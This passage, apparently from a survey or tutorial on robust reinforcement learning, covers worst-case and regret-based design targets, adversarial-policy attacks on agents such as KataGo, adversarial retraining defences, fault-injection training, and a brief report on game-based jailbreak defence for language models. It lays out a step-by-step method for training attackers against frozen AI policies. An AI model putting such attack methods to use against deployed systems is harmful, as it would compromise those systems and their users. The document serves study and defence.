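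The average can cover opponents as well as faults if the designer assigns probabilities, called a prior, to the opponents' goals. If the prior gives a working partner a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three kinds 0.1, Rely averages 7.6, Check 7.1 and Solo 4. If it gives a working partner 0.5, random failure 0.1, and self-interested and hostile partners 0.2 each, Check averages more than Rely, 6.4 against 5.8.

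A designer can minimise expected regret instead, as Kazari and Dán do for teams facing adversaries of unknown type:

Σ q(d) Regret(π, d)

For a fixed prior and opponents with fixed behaviour, minimising expected regret gives the same policy as maximising expected return, because the best achievable return for each d does not depend on the learner's policy. The regret value is still useful because it shows how much the robot would gain on average by learning the partner's type before it chooses. Under the first prior, this is 1.1 for Rely.

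How much the prior matters depends on the payoffs. Let w, f, o and h be the probabilities of a partner that works, fails at random, serves its own goal or is hostile. Rely beats Check when

2w > 2f + 5o + 2h

So the designer of this robot should put more effort into estimating how common self-interested partners are than how common hostile ones are, even though hostile partners do more damage.

The weakness of the prior is that an opponent may respond to the policy. Suppose an outsider can, with some effort, compromise the partner. This takes 10 points from a robot that Relies and nothing from one that goes Solo. If the designer finds that h is low while the robots Check, and deploys Rely for that reason, h may then rise.

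### Friend, foe or chance

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test in which the best behaviour depends on who places the reward. The agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to choose. In the white room, the reward is placed at random.

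In the green room the agent should pick a box and stick to it, so that the friend can predict its choice. In the red room, where it faces the foe, it should choose at random. In the white room it should find out which box pays more often and keep choosing that one. An agent that flips a coin every time will find the reward in about half the episodes in any room. This is a sound guarantee against the foe, but in the green room the agent misses about half the rewards it could get.

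Leike's group trained two algorithms separately in each room. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned random policies where it needed them and came close to the best possible return in all three rooms. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did well in the friend's room and, in most runs, in the room where chance placed the rewards. In the foe's room, it learned to walk into a wall until one of the random moves that its training procedure inserts for exploration carried it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the share of random moves fell towards 1%. The result illustrates that a learning target is of little use if the algorithm cannot represent the policy needed to meet it. Since each agent trained in only one room, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could work out who was placing the rewards.

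There are also degrees of hostility. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, describe an environment that starts from a default distribution Q(z) over its moves and shifts it according to the agent's strategy:

P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(β U(z))

U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment makes move z. When β is zero the environment ignores the agent, a positive β makes it friendly, and a negative β makes it adversarial. In one test, a machine hides a reward behind one of two arms, with default probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A player who flips a coin wins half the time at every β. A player who pulls one arm for 500 rounds and then the other for 500 is predictable, which helps in a friendly environment and hurts more as the environment becomes more hostile. For this player, the formula gives an average of 0.72 at β = 1, 0.50 at β = 0, 0.28 at β = −1 and 0.13 at β = −2.

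### The dispute over worst-case targets

Defenders of worst-case targets point out that an opponent can search for disastrous actions. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* rejects the argument that disaster is unlikely because few of the possible actions are disastrous. That argument is sound for random faults but not against an opponent who searches, and the essay warns that people often confuse the two situations.

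A separate argument comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that survives constant eavesdropping also works when nobody is listening. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic cases. Both points are good for encryption, which burdens its users little, but weaker for the robot, which gives up 6 of its 10 points if it goes Solo when its partner works.

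Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) object to this loss in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, arguing that real attackers often fall short of the worst case. Well-protected sensors may limit how often and how strongly they can act, and the optimal attack is hard to learn. In the robot's table, Solo has the highest expected return only if the partner is more than 50% likely to be hostile. A designer who doesn't believe this needs another reason to choose Solo, such as an opponent who can decide when to attack.

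Liu's group proposes a target that follows the attackers who actually turn up. If the learner uses policy π_t in episode t and meets attacker d_t, its regret over T episodes is

Regret(T) = max over π of Σ [ V(π, d_t) − V(π_t, d_t) ]

Regret here compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, whereas Savage's regret compares it with the best policy for each disturbance separately. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small average regret per episode within a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, even when the attacker can replace each true state with just one false one. They therefore prepare a small set of policies before deployment and let the learner switch among them. This approach makes sense where a bad episode is tolerable. It is of little use if the first successful attack would destroy the robot, because a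 low average over thousands of episodes doesn't rule out a single disastrous one.

Replacing maximin with minimax regret removes only some of the excess caution. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who must judge whether a statement is true from signals of unknown reliability, which may be perfect or worthless. Under maximin, the worst case is that the signals are worthless, so the person ignores them. Under minimax regret, a person who starts at even odds and sees one favourable signal should believe the statement with probability 3/4. With more data, the person eventually learns the truth, provided the signals are at least slightly informative. But the error shrinks like e^(−C√n) in the number of signals n, whereas it would shrink exponentially in n if the person knew how reliable the signals were. Doubling the exponent therefore takes four times as much data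 instead of twice as much.

### What the designer must know first

Designers should first ask whether anyone can pick the disturbance after seeing the policy. If someone can, and the loss would be unacceptable, maximin is justified. The opponent's budget then has to be realistic, because a single unrealistic entry in D can determine the result.

If nobody can respond to the policy in this way, expected return is justified once the designer has measured how often each fault occurs and can tolerate an occasional bad outcome. If large losses matter more than their effect on the average, CVaR is better, but it needs more data because an estimate for the worst 1% of 1,000 recorded episodes uses only ten of them.

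A prior over opponents requires evidence about which opponents the learner will meet, and some reason to think they won't change their behaviour once they know its policy. The designer should also try other plausible priors. If the best policy is the same under all of them, the exact probabilities don't matter. If it changes, as it did for the robot, the designer knows which probabilities to measure next.

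Minimax regret suits a designer who can list the possible disturbances and estimate the best achievable return under each, but can't justify assigning them probabilities. The designer should then check how the resulting policy performs in ordinary conditions, since minimax regret alone may not ensure good performance there.

Most systems face more than one kind of threat, and the targets can be combined. One way is to set a minimum return for the hostile case and maximise expected return among the policies that meet it. If the robot must earn at least 2 with a hostile partner, Rely is ruled out, and Check has the highest expected return of the remaining policies under the first prior, at 7.1. The minimum therefore lowers expected return by 0.5 compared with Rely.

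## Training against adversarial policies

A designer whose threat model includes a hostile player needs such a player to train against. Designing one by hand is hard because the winning strategy may be one that few people would think of, such as a goalkeeper lying down. Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find such strategies, and other researchers have since used the same approach to beat far stronger players. The approach can also produce opponents for a learner to practise against. How much that practice protects the learner is less certain, and the best evidence comes from the board game Go.

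### How to find an attacker

The attack has four steps:

1. Freeze the victim's policy.
2. Build the frozen policy into the attacker's simulator, which then draws the victim's action at every step.
3. Reward the attacker only at the end of an episode, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a tie.
4. Train the attacker with a standard algorithm until its win rate stops rising.

A successful attack also measures the victim. The exploitability of a policy π is the gap between what the best possible opponent earns against it and what that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly:

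Exploitability(π) = max over π̄ of U(π, π̄) − U*

U is the opponent's expected return, and U* is its value under perfect play. Nobody can compute the maximum of U in a large game, but any trained attacker gives a lower bound on it. If perfect players would each win half their games and an attacker wins 97% of its games against the learner, the learner's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better attacker may exist.

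Another group had trained the victims in Gleave's experiments for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. This form of self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself, was meant to make the agents robust. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. In the game where one humanoid must run past another, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker.

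In the running game, blockers that moved at random or not at all almost never won, so adversarial blockers don't win just by being unfamiliar. The evidence is less clear for the penalty shoot-out, where goalkeepers of the same two kinds won 30% to 50% of games. The striker's trouble is therefore partly with unusual goalkeepers in general.

To find out how the adversary wins, Gleave's group hid it from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against the runner rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary therefore wins mainly through what the runner sees, not by getting in its way. Extra information never lowers the expected return of an ideally rational agent, but it did for these networks. A designer could remove the weakness by removing the sensor that observes the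 opponent, but the runner would then lose many more ordinary games.

The attack worked much less well in sumo matches between four-legged robots than between humanoids. Gleave's group link this to how many coordinates of the victim's observations the adversary can influence, which is 15 for the four-legged body and 24 for the humanoid. But a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

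They then tried the obvious defence and continued the runner's training in two ways. One runner trained only against the adversary. The other faced either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random each episode. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10% against both runners. The first runner largely lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The second kept more of it, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from just under half before the extra training.

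Repeating the attack produced new adversaries that still beat both retrained runners, but did so by lying where the runners would trip over them. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it. Retraining had apparently removed one kind of weakness, and Gleave's group hoped that more retraining would remove others.

### Putting the adversary into training

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) made an adversary part of training from the start, to deal with inaccurate simulators rather than hostile players. A policy that works in simulation often fails on a real robot because friction or mass differs from its simulated value. Pinto's group treated such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion.

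One method trains a second agent to push the robot at chosen points, such as the feet of a walking robot, and rewards it with the negative of the robot's reward. The goal is a maximin policy for the robot, which maximizes its reward against the adversary that lowers that reward most. The two agents take turns training, starting with the robot, and each trains for some iterations while the other's policy is frozen.

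Pinto's group trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On four of the five simulated tasks, their method gave a higher average return than ordinary training, even with no adversary present. On the easiest, balancing a pendulum, the two methods did about equally well. These results are better than expected, since training for the worst case normally lowers performance in calm conditions. They are probably better because the adversary supplies useful practice. Pinto's group compare this to hard-example mining, in which a learner concentrates on the examples it gets wrong.

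A robot trained against only one adversary may learn to resist that adversary's behavior and little else. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) proposes training several adversaries and drawing one at random for each episode.

In rock-paper-scissors, training against many past opponents makes the learner's average policy robust, but not its latest one. If the learner and the adversary take turns answering each other's latest move, the learner goes from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, without end. If each instead answers the average of everything the other has played so far, the proportions in which the learner has played the three moves approach one third each, which is the maximin policy. But the learner's latest policy is still a single move, which an informed opponent beats every time. The designer therefore has to deploy a random mixture of the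 learner's past versions, or a new policy that imitates the mixture.

The full defence is a loop:

1. Freeze the learner and train one or more attackers against it.
2. Add the attackers to a pool and keep the old ones.
3. Train the learner on a mixture of ordinary episodes and episodes against the pool.
4. Check the learner against ordinary opponents and against every attacker in the pool.
5. Return to the first step until new attackers can't win within the training budget that the threat model allows them.

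The number of attackers depends largely on the available compute, because each one needs its own training run. Using several attackers helps only if they find different weaknesses, so it makes sense to start them from different initial policies.

The adversary's strength needs tuning. In Pinto's method, the limit on the adversary's force acts like the fraction α in CVaR, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes. The method is ordinary training if the adversary can apply no force, but if it can apply too much, the robot never succeeds and learning becomes unstable. The designer can also use knowledge of the robot to aim the adversary at likely weak points, or let it do things no opponent could, such as suddenly changing the friction.

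Researchers agree less about how often to refresh the attackers. Pinto's group alternate between training the learner and training the attacker throughout. Gleave's group suggest continually adding new agents to the pool but letting each one train against a fixed opponent for a long time. They hope this will keep the agents out of local equilibria, where neither side gains from a small change to its policy but one could still beat the other with a large change.

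### The attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots were already clumsy, so their weakness could have come from limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its tree search looks ahead through possible continuations. Programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang's group estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

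The attackers trained against the Go program KataGo could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they could not read its weights. An untrained attacker loses every game against a strong opponent and so learns slowly. The attackers therefore started against early versions of KataGo and, as they improved, moved on to later versions and then to KataGo with more search.

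The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Wang's group then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

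Repeating the attack on the patched version revealed a more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

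The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats a program that beats professionals. With no further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert in Wang's group learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

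### Three defences in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table gives its main results, and Wang's for the undefended program and an early version of the first defence. All attackers used 600 visits per move. The last column is the attacker's total training compute as a share of the victim's, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from. For comparison, a copy of the victim would take 100% of the compute and win half its games.

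| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
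| Added positions, May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker from the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network architecture | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang's group put the original attacker's compute at 14% of KataGo's. The 10% is a later estimate by Tseng's group.)

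KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers won again. Tseng's group also found a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the group's attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng's group then retrained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo, and it won 75% of games.

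For the second defence, Tseng's group ran the loop of attack and retraining for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself. The group had first tried other proportions and found that too many adversarial games weakened the victim's ordinary play, while too few slowed its progress against the attacker. In each round, the victim trained until its win rate levelled off, and the attacker trained until it won most games at a chosen search level or used up its compute allowance.

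The final victim beat all the attackers it had trained against over eight rounds. It still lost to the attacker trained against it in the ninth round, and to two others that had not trained against its intermediate versions. Those two won 81% and 91% of games when the victim searched with 512 visits but 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the training did make some attacks easier to defeat with more search. The ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

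The third defence tested whether KataGo's vulnerability comes from its convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng's group trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

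The 467% in the last row is high because the transformer program had relatively little training and the attacker's total includes all the compute used to train the original cyclic attacker. Retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the victim. This row is weaker evidence than the others that attacks need little compute, but it does count against the idea that convolution causes the weakness.

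### Why the loop stops short

The attackers in the Go loop differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. A person who knows how to beat one would almost certainly beat them all. The victim learned to beat each one and then lost to the next. It had overfitted to the variations it had seen and hadn't learned what a human player learns about rings in general.

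Training can also overstate its own success because the attacker has to solve a hard problem too. If V(π, π̄) is the learner's expected return against attacker π̄, and π̃ is the attacker that training actually found, then

V(π, π̃) ≥ min over π̄ of V(π, π̄)

and the gap can be large when π̃ is stuck in a local optimum. This seems to have happened in the Go loop. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims, which made those victims look robust. The ninth attacker later beat every victim from the loop, including these three.

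Designers cannot easily tell when an attacker is stuck. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with strong search. A designer who had stopped training earlier could have concluded that KataGo was safe.

Instability is a further problem, and it can arise in very small games. Suppose the learner controls a number x, the adversary controls y, and the learner's payoff is xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both sides take a small step η in the direction that helps them, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. Then

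(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

so every step takes the pair farther from the equilibrium. Taking turns stops the drift, but the pair then circles the equilibrium without reaching it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews similar trouble in Pinto's method. Other researchers found that it can fail to converge even on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control. The same review cites the complaint that the method has no explicit term for risk and so can't be relied on to avoid catastrophes.

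The training loop in Go failed because new attacks kept turning up, not because the two sides cycled as in rock-paper-scissors. Both the victim and the adversary kept beating opponents from earlier rounds. The victim's training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped it keep its defenses against old attacks.

Finding new attacks also took far more compute than learning to defend against known ones. Across the nine rounds, Tseng's group spent 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on attack, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim took 8 GPU-days to learn its defence and the next attacker took 1,195. The loop can therefore continue only as fast as someone finds new attacks.

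The defended program gained partial protection but became weaker in ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final victim. Tseng's group may have caused some of this loss by switching off several of KataGo's usual training settings to keep the experiment simple.

### Does robustness come with capability?

Many people would expect a sufficiently capable agent to become robust without special effort. Idealised self-play provably converges to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Skill should also help because strong players have already corrected the easy mistakes. Wang's group cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real games become more transitive at higher levels of skill, so a player who beats strong opponents can usually beat weak ones too.

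Go should have suited this view better than almost any other task. KataGo plays far above human level, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial. Tseng's group point out that a perfect Go player would be both strong and unexploitable, so the two aims don't conflict in principle. Yet Wang's group exploited weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited before, even though it had been in public use since 2019.

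More search lowers the attackers' win rates, and in two cases it nearly defeated them. But the original cyclic attack's win rate fell only from 97% to 72% when KataGo's search grew about 2,400-fold. Extra search helps much less if the network that guides it misjudges the decisive positions.

Tseng's group propose a demanding standard, under which a system is "human-robust" if no ordinary skilled person, taking over at a well-chosen moment and without hindsight, could reliably do much better. None of the defended Go programs comes close to meeting it, because an amateur who took over in time could capture the stones inside the ring.

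It is still unclear whether highly capable agents are vulnerable in general or only when they learn the way these did. Wang's group acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In self-play, an agent's only opponent has the same strengths and blind spots as the agent itself, which Tseng's group consider a likely cause of the cyclic weakness. They suggest two methods that might find such weaknesses automatically, but tested neither against cyclic attacks. Policy-space response oracles train each new policy against a calculated mixture of earlier ones, while DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego.

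### Cheaper attackers and newer defences

A defender can find attacks faster by giving the attackers privileged information. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) let attackers in a simulated football game observe the victim's internal state at every step. One version received the probabilities of the victim's next actions and its estimate of how well it would do, another received the activity in the last layer of its network, and a third received all of this. They trained attackers against 20 victims. Attackers that received the network's activity did as well after 5 million steps as attackers without privileged information did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

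Casper's group argue that such access favours the defence, because developers can always look inside their own model and outsiders usually can't. The argument is weaker for a model whose weights are public. The group attacked fixed victims and did not retrain them, so the benefit for the defensive loop is an inference. If the tenfold saving carried over to Go, attack would still take nearly twice the resources of defence. The actual saving might well be smaller, since the Go attackers could already query the victim's network.

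Another approach finds an agent's weaknesses without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a gradient-free method that searches for varied situations in which a trained agent fails. The same work describes MAESTRO, which chooses training environments and opponents as pairs, because an opponent may expose a weakness only in certain environments.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks beyond two-player games, in settings with several parties where the attacker works through agents that are not the victim's direct opponents. Simple retraining did not protect the victims well. The paper calls PATROL, a defence that treats training as a game between attacker and defender, more promising in principle, but PATROL assumes a zero-sum game between one attacker and one victim, and a defender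 who knows about the attacker's agent beforehand. The paper concludes that its attack is very hard to stop with existing techniques, though this assessment comes from the attack's designers and covers only a few defences.

The most encouraging recent results come from language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains one model to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another to resist them. It then tests the finished models by running three established attacks directly against them, so the attacks could adapt to the defence. Success rates fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for PAIR and from 48.8% to 10.0% for TAP, both of which write readable prompts. The rate for the third attack, GCG, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% achieved by an earlier defence. Training had concentrated on readable prompts, which probably explains why it helped less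 against GCG.

These success rates are not comparable with win rates in Go. The three attacks are general methods, whereas in the Go experiments a new attacker trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days against one particular victim. The language-model result shows that game-based training can protect against several attacks that were not used in training, but not how the model would fare against an opponent that kept learning.

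Tseng's group suggest updating the victim during deployment, so that it too learns while attackers search for a weakness. The attacks above all depend on the victim being frozen, which would no longer be true. However, developers could no longer validate a model and then leave it unchanged, and an opponent could try to influence what the victim learns.

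## Training for random component failures

Random component failures, such as a seized motor, occur regardless of the learner's weaknesses, so a designer can prepare for them without a trained opponent. The learner needs practice with broken parts, which a simulator can easily supply. Spare parts and voting can hide some failures from the learner, and training has to deal with the rest. Choosing which failures to practise is hard, because most failures at most moments do little harm and the learner gains little from practising them.

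### Breaking parts in a simulator

The common faults are easy to imitate:

| Fault | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Weak or dead motor | Multiplies the motor's torque by a number between 0 and 1 (0 if dead) |
| Seized joint | Holds the joint at its current angle whatever the command |
| Lost sensor | Replaces the reading with a constant, the last good value or noise |
| Dropped message | Deletes the message or delivers an old one |
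| Computing error | Flips a bit, or sets a module's output to its minimum or maximum |
| Teammate that stops | Removes the teammate, or makes it do nothing |
| Erratic teammate | Replaces its actions with random ones |

The designer also chooses when a fault starts and how long it lasts. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68 kg four-legged robot to keep walking after it loses a motor. In each training episode of up to 20 seconds, their simulator picked one of the twelve joints and a starting time at random, and weakened that joint's motor until the episode ended. Because the fault could begin mid-stride, the robot practised responding to the failure as well as walking with the damage.

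How the simulator represents a failure also matters. If it replaces a lost distance reading with 0, the learner can't tell a dead sensor from a wall right in front of it. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, faced this problem with simulated drones that collect readings from ground sensors. Their simpler network received −1 in the slots of missing drones, while the other received a flag marking those slots as empty and ignored them. Both eventually succeeded in nearly all missions, but the simpler network took 9.8 million training steps to reach a steady 90% success rate, and the other took 5.3 million. The networks also differed in other ways, so the flag may not account for all of the difference.

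In plain fault injection, the simulator draws a fault d with probability q(d) before each episode, and the learner then trains with its usual algorithm. Over many episodes, this maximises the expected return over the faults, Σ q(d) V(π, d).

### The trouble with random timing

In the earlier example, a random fault occurs in a weak state about once in 100,000 steps, so a training run of 25 million steps contains only about 250 examples of the failure that matters most.

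In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. They injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a safety hazard. They then built a statistical model of how an error spreads from the software to the car's motion, and used it to search 98,400 possible faults for ones that would leave the car less free road than it needs to stop. The search took under four hours and found 561, of which 460 caused hazards when injected. These occurred in just 68 of 7,200 driving scenes. In one example, a fault raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 just as another car cuts in and shrinks the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, though the same fault might have been harmless a second earlier.

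The difference between 460 hazards and none is partly due to the different kinds of fault tested. If all 5,000 random faults had come from the list of 98,400, about 23 should have been known hazards. But some were single-bit errors in a processor, and fewer than 2% of those errors changed what the car did. Even on the list, only about one fault in 200 was a confirmed hazard, so a learner that practised on random draws from it would spend nearly all its time on the others.

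One remedy is to raise the fault rate. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) uses a "coach", a program that sets the probability that each agent crashes in the next episode. The coach can keep the rate fixed, raise it steadily, or adjust it to the team's performance. All three schedules control how many agents crash, but which ones crash is still random. Raising the rate tenfold therefore multiplies useful and useless failures alike by ten, and the team learns to act in an environment where failures are constant.

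### Practising the aftermath

Sometimes a learner can withstand failures without training on them. Lamenza and colleagues trained three drone policies, with each drone's probability of failing at each step set to 0, 0.0005 or 0.002. A drone that failed was gone for the rest of the mission. They tested all three policies at each of these rates. At the highest rate, the policy trained without failures completed 99.66% of its missions, while the other two completed 98.92% and 99.60%.

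The likely reason is that all three had trained with teams of one to eight drones. When a team of six loses a drone, the remaining five have already trained as a team of that size. A policy trained only with five drones did much worse as failures became more common. The test included failure probabilities up to 1, at which every drone but one disappears after the first step.

Small teams need extra practice because each step gives the shared policy only one piece of experience per drone. Lamenza's group therefore drew each team size N with probability proportional to 1/N, so a single drone came up in 37% of episodes and a team of eight in 5%, instead of 12.5% each. Compared with equal probabilities, this raised the success rate of single drones by 9.7 percentage points.

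They trained each policy only once, so the small differences between the three could be luck. Losses were also easy to recover from, because the surviving drones learned of each one immediately and any one drone could in principle finish the job alone. But the approach should carry over to other failures that leave the learner in a situation where an episode can start. The designer can then start episodes there and ignore when the failure happens. This doesn't work for a teammate that stays on the team and behaves erratically, because that situation doesn't resemble having a smaller team.

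### How MARTA chooses its faults

Mguni and colleagues designed their method, MARTA, for teams in which a member may stop following its policy. It adds two more learners to the training. The Switcher chooses when a malfunction occurs and which agent has it, and the Adversary chooses what the faulty agent does. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Every team member proposes an action, and the Adversary proposes a faulty action for every member.
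2. The Switcher outputs 0 for no malfunction, or the number i of one agent.
3. If it outputs i, the faulty action replaces agent i's own. The others act as they intended.
4. The team receives the reward r and the Adversary receives −r. The Switcher also receives −r, and pays a cost c if it caused a malfunction.
5. All of them update their policies from what happened.

The Adversary either picks actions at random, like a faulty controller, or learns to pick the actions that hurt the team most. After training, the designer discards the Switcher and the Adversary, so the team's policies need no extra computation when deployed.

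The Switcher maximises

v_S(s) = −E [ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + c · 1[gₜ ≠ 0] ) ]

where gₜ is its output at step t and 1[gₜ ≠ 0] equals 1 when it causes a malfunction and 0 otherwise. The best Switcher strikes in a state s only if the damage exceeds the cost:

max over a of Q(s, a) − min over i, aᵢ of [ max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ] > c

Q(s, a) is the value of the joint action a, and a₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i. The first term is the value the team can get when no agent malfunctions. The second is the value that remains after the worst single malfunction, if the others respond as well as possible. The formula slightly favors the team because it assumes the others already know the faulty action when they respond.

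Suppose a table-carrying team loses 1 point when a robot stalls on open floor, 4 at a doorway and 20 on the stairs. With c = 10, the Switcher triggers malfunctions only on the stairs, and with c = 2 it triggers them at doorways too. As c approaches zero, it triggers them everywhere, and if the Adversary is the worst-case kind, MARTA becomes the always-on worst-case training it was meant to improve on. With c above 20, the Switcher never triggers a malfunction, so the team trains without any. In Traffic Junction, a game where simulated cars must cross junctions without colliding, a trained Switcher concentrated its malfunctions at intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave.

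The right value of c is hard to know in advance, because it has to be in the units of the task's reward. A second version, MARTA-B, replaces the cost with a budget of n malfunctions. It adds the number remaining,

yₜ = n − (malfunctions so far)

to the state that the Switcher observes, so the Switcher can learn to save its last malfunction for a moment when it will do real damage. A count is easier to interpret than a cost, but this one limits the malfunctions during training. It is not an estimate of how many faults the team will meet in use.

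### What the theorem covers

Mguni's group prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a single minimax value from every state:

v*(s) = min over g of max over π of v(s | π, g) = max over π of min over g of v(s | π, g)

Here g is the Switcher's policy, π is the team's joint policy, and the Adversary always plays its best response. The proof uses an update that takes any guess V about the value of each state and returns a new guess:

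(TV)(s) = min { c + min over i, aᵢ of [ max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, a) ], max over a of Q(s, a) }

with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Each application of T shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times what it was. With γ = 0.99, the difference halves in about 69 applications. Every starting guess therefore leads to the same answer.

The theorem assumes that the process is ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run statistics are constant and don't depend on where it started. It also assumes that the reward has a finite mean square and that the Switcher, whatever its policy, intervenes only a finite number of times in total. The last assumption fits the budget version well, but it rules out a Switcher that intervenes at every step of an endless task, which a cost near zero encourages.

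The contraction argument shows that T has one fixed point, but not that the minimum and maximum can be swapped. In games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, the swap usually requires letting the players randomise, so this step deserves a careful check.

The group also prove that a form of Q-learning converges to the solution if it represents its values with a table or a linear function. They acknowledge that these guarantees do not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

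### What MARTA achieved

The experiments used four environments. In Traffic Junction the agents avoid collisions, in SimpleTag they chase an evader, in level-based foraging they collect food that one agent may be too weak to collect alone, and in StarCraft they fight battles. Mguni's group added MARTA to QMIX and VDN, two standard methods for training teams that combine a value for each agent into a value for the whole team. The table shows the average return under malfunctions at the end of training, with the standard deviation over three complete training runs, each started from a different random seed.

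| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Gain | Gain with VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% | 37.8% |
| SimpleTag | 395.3 ± 14.8 | 479.8 ± 26.2 | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% | 3.2% |
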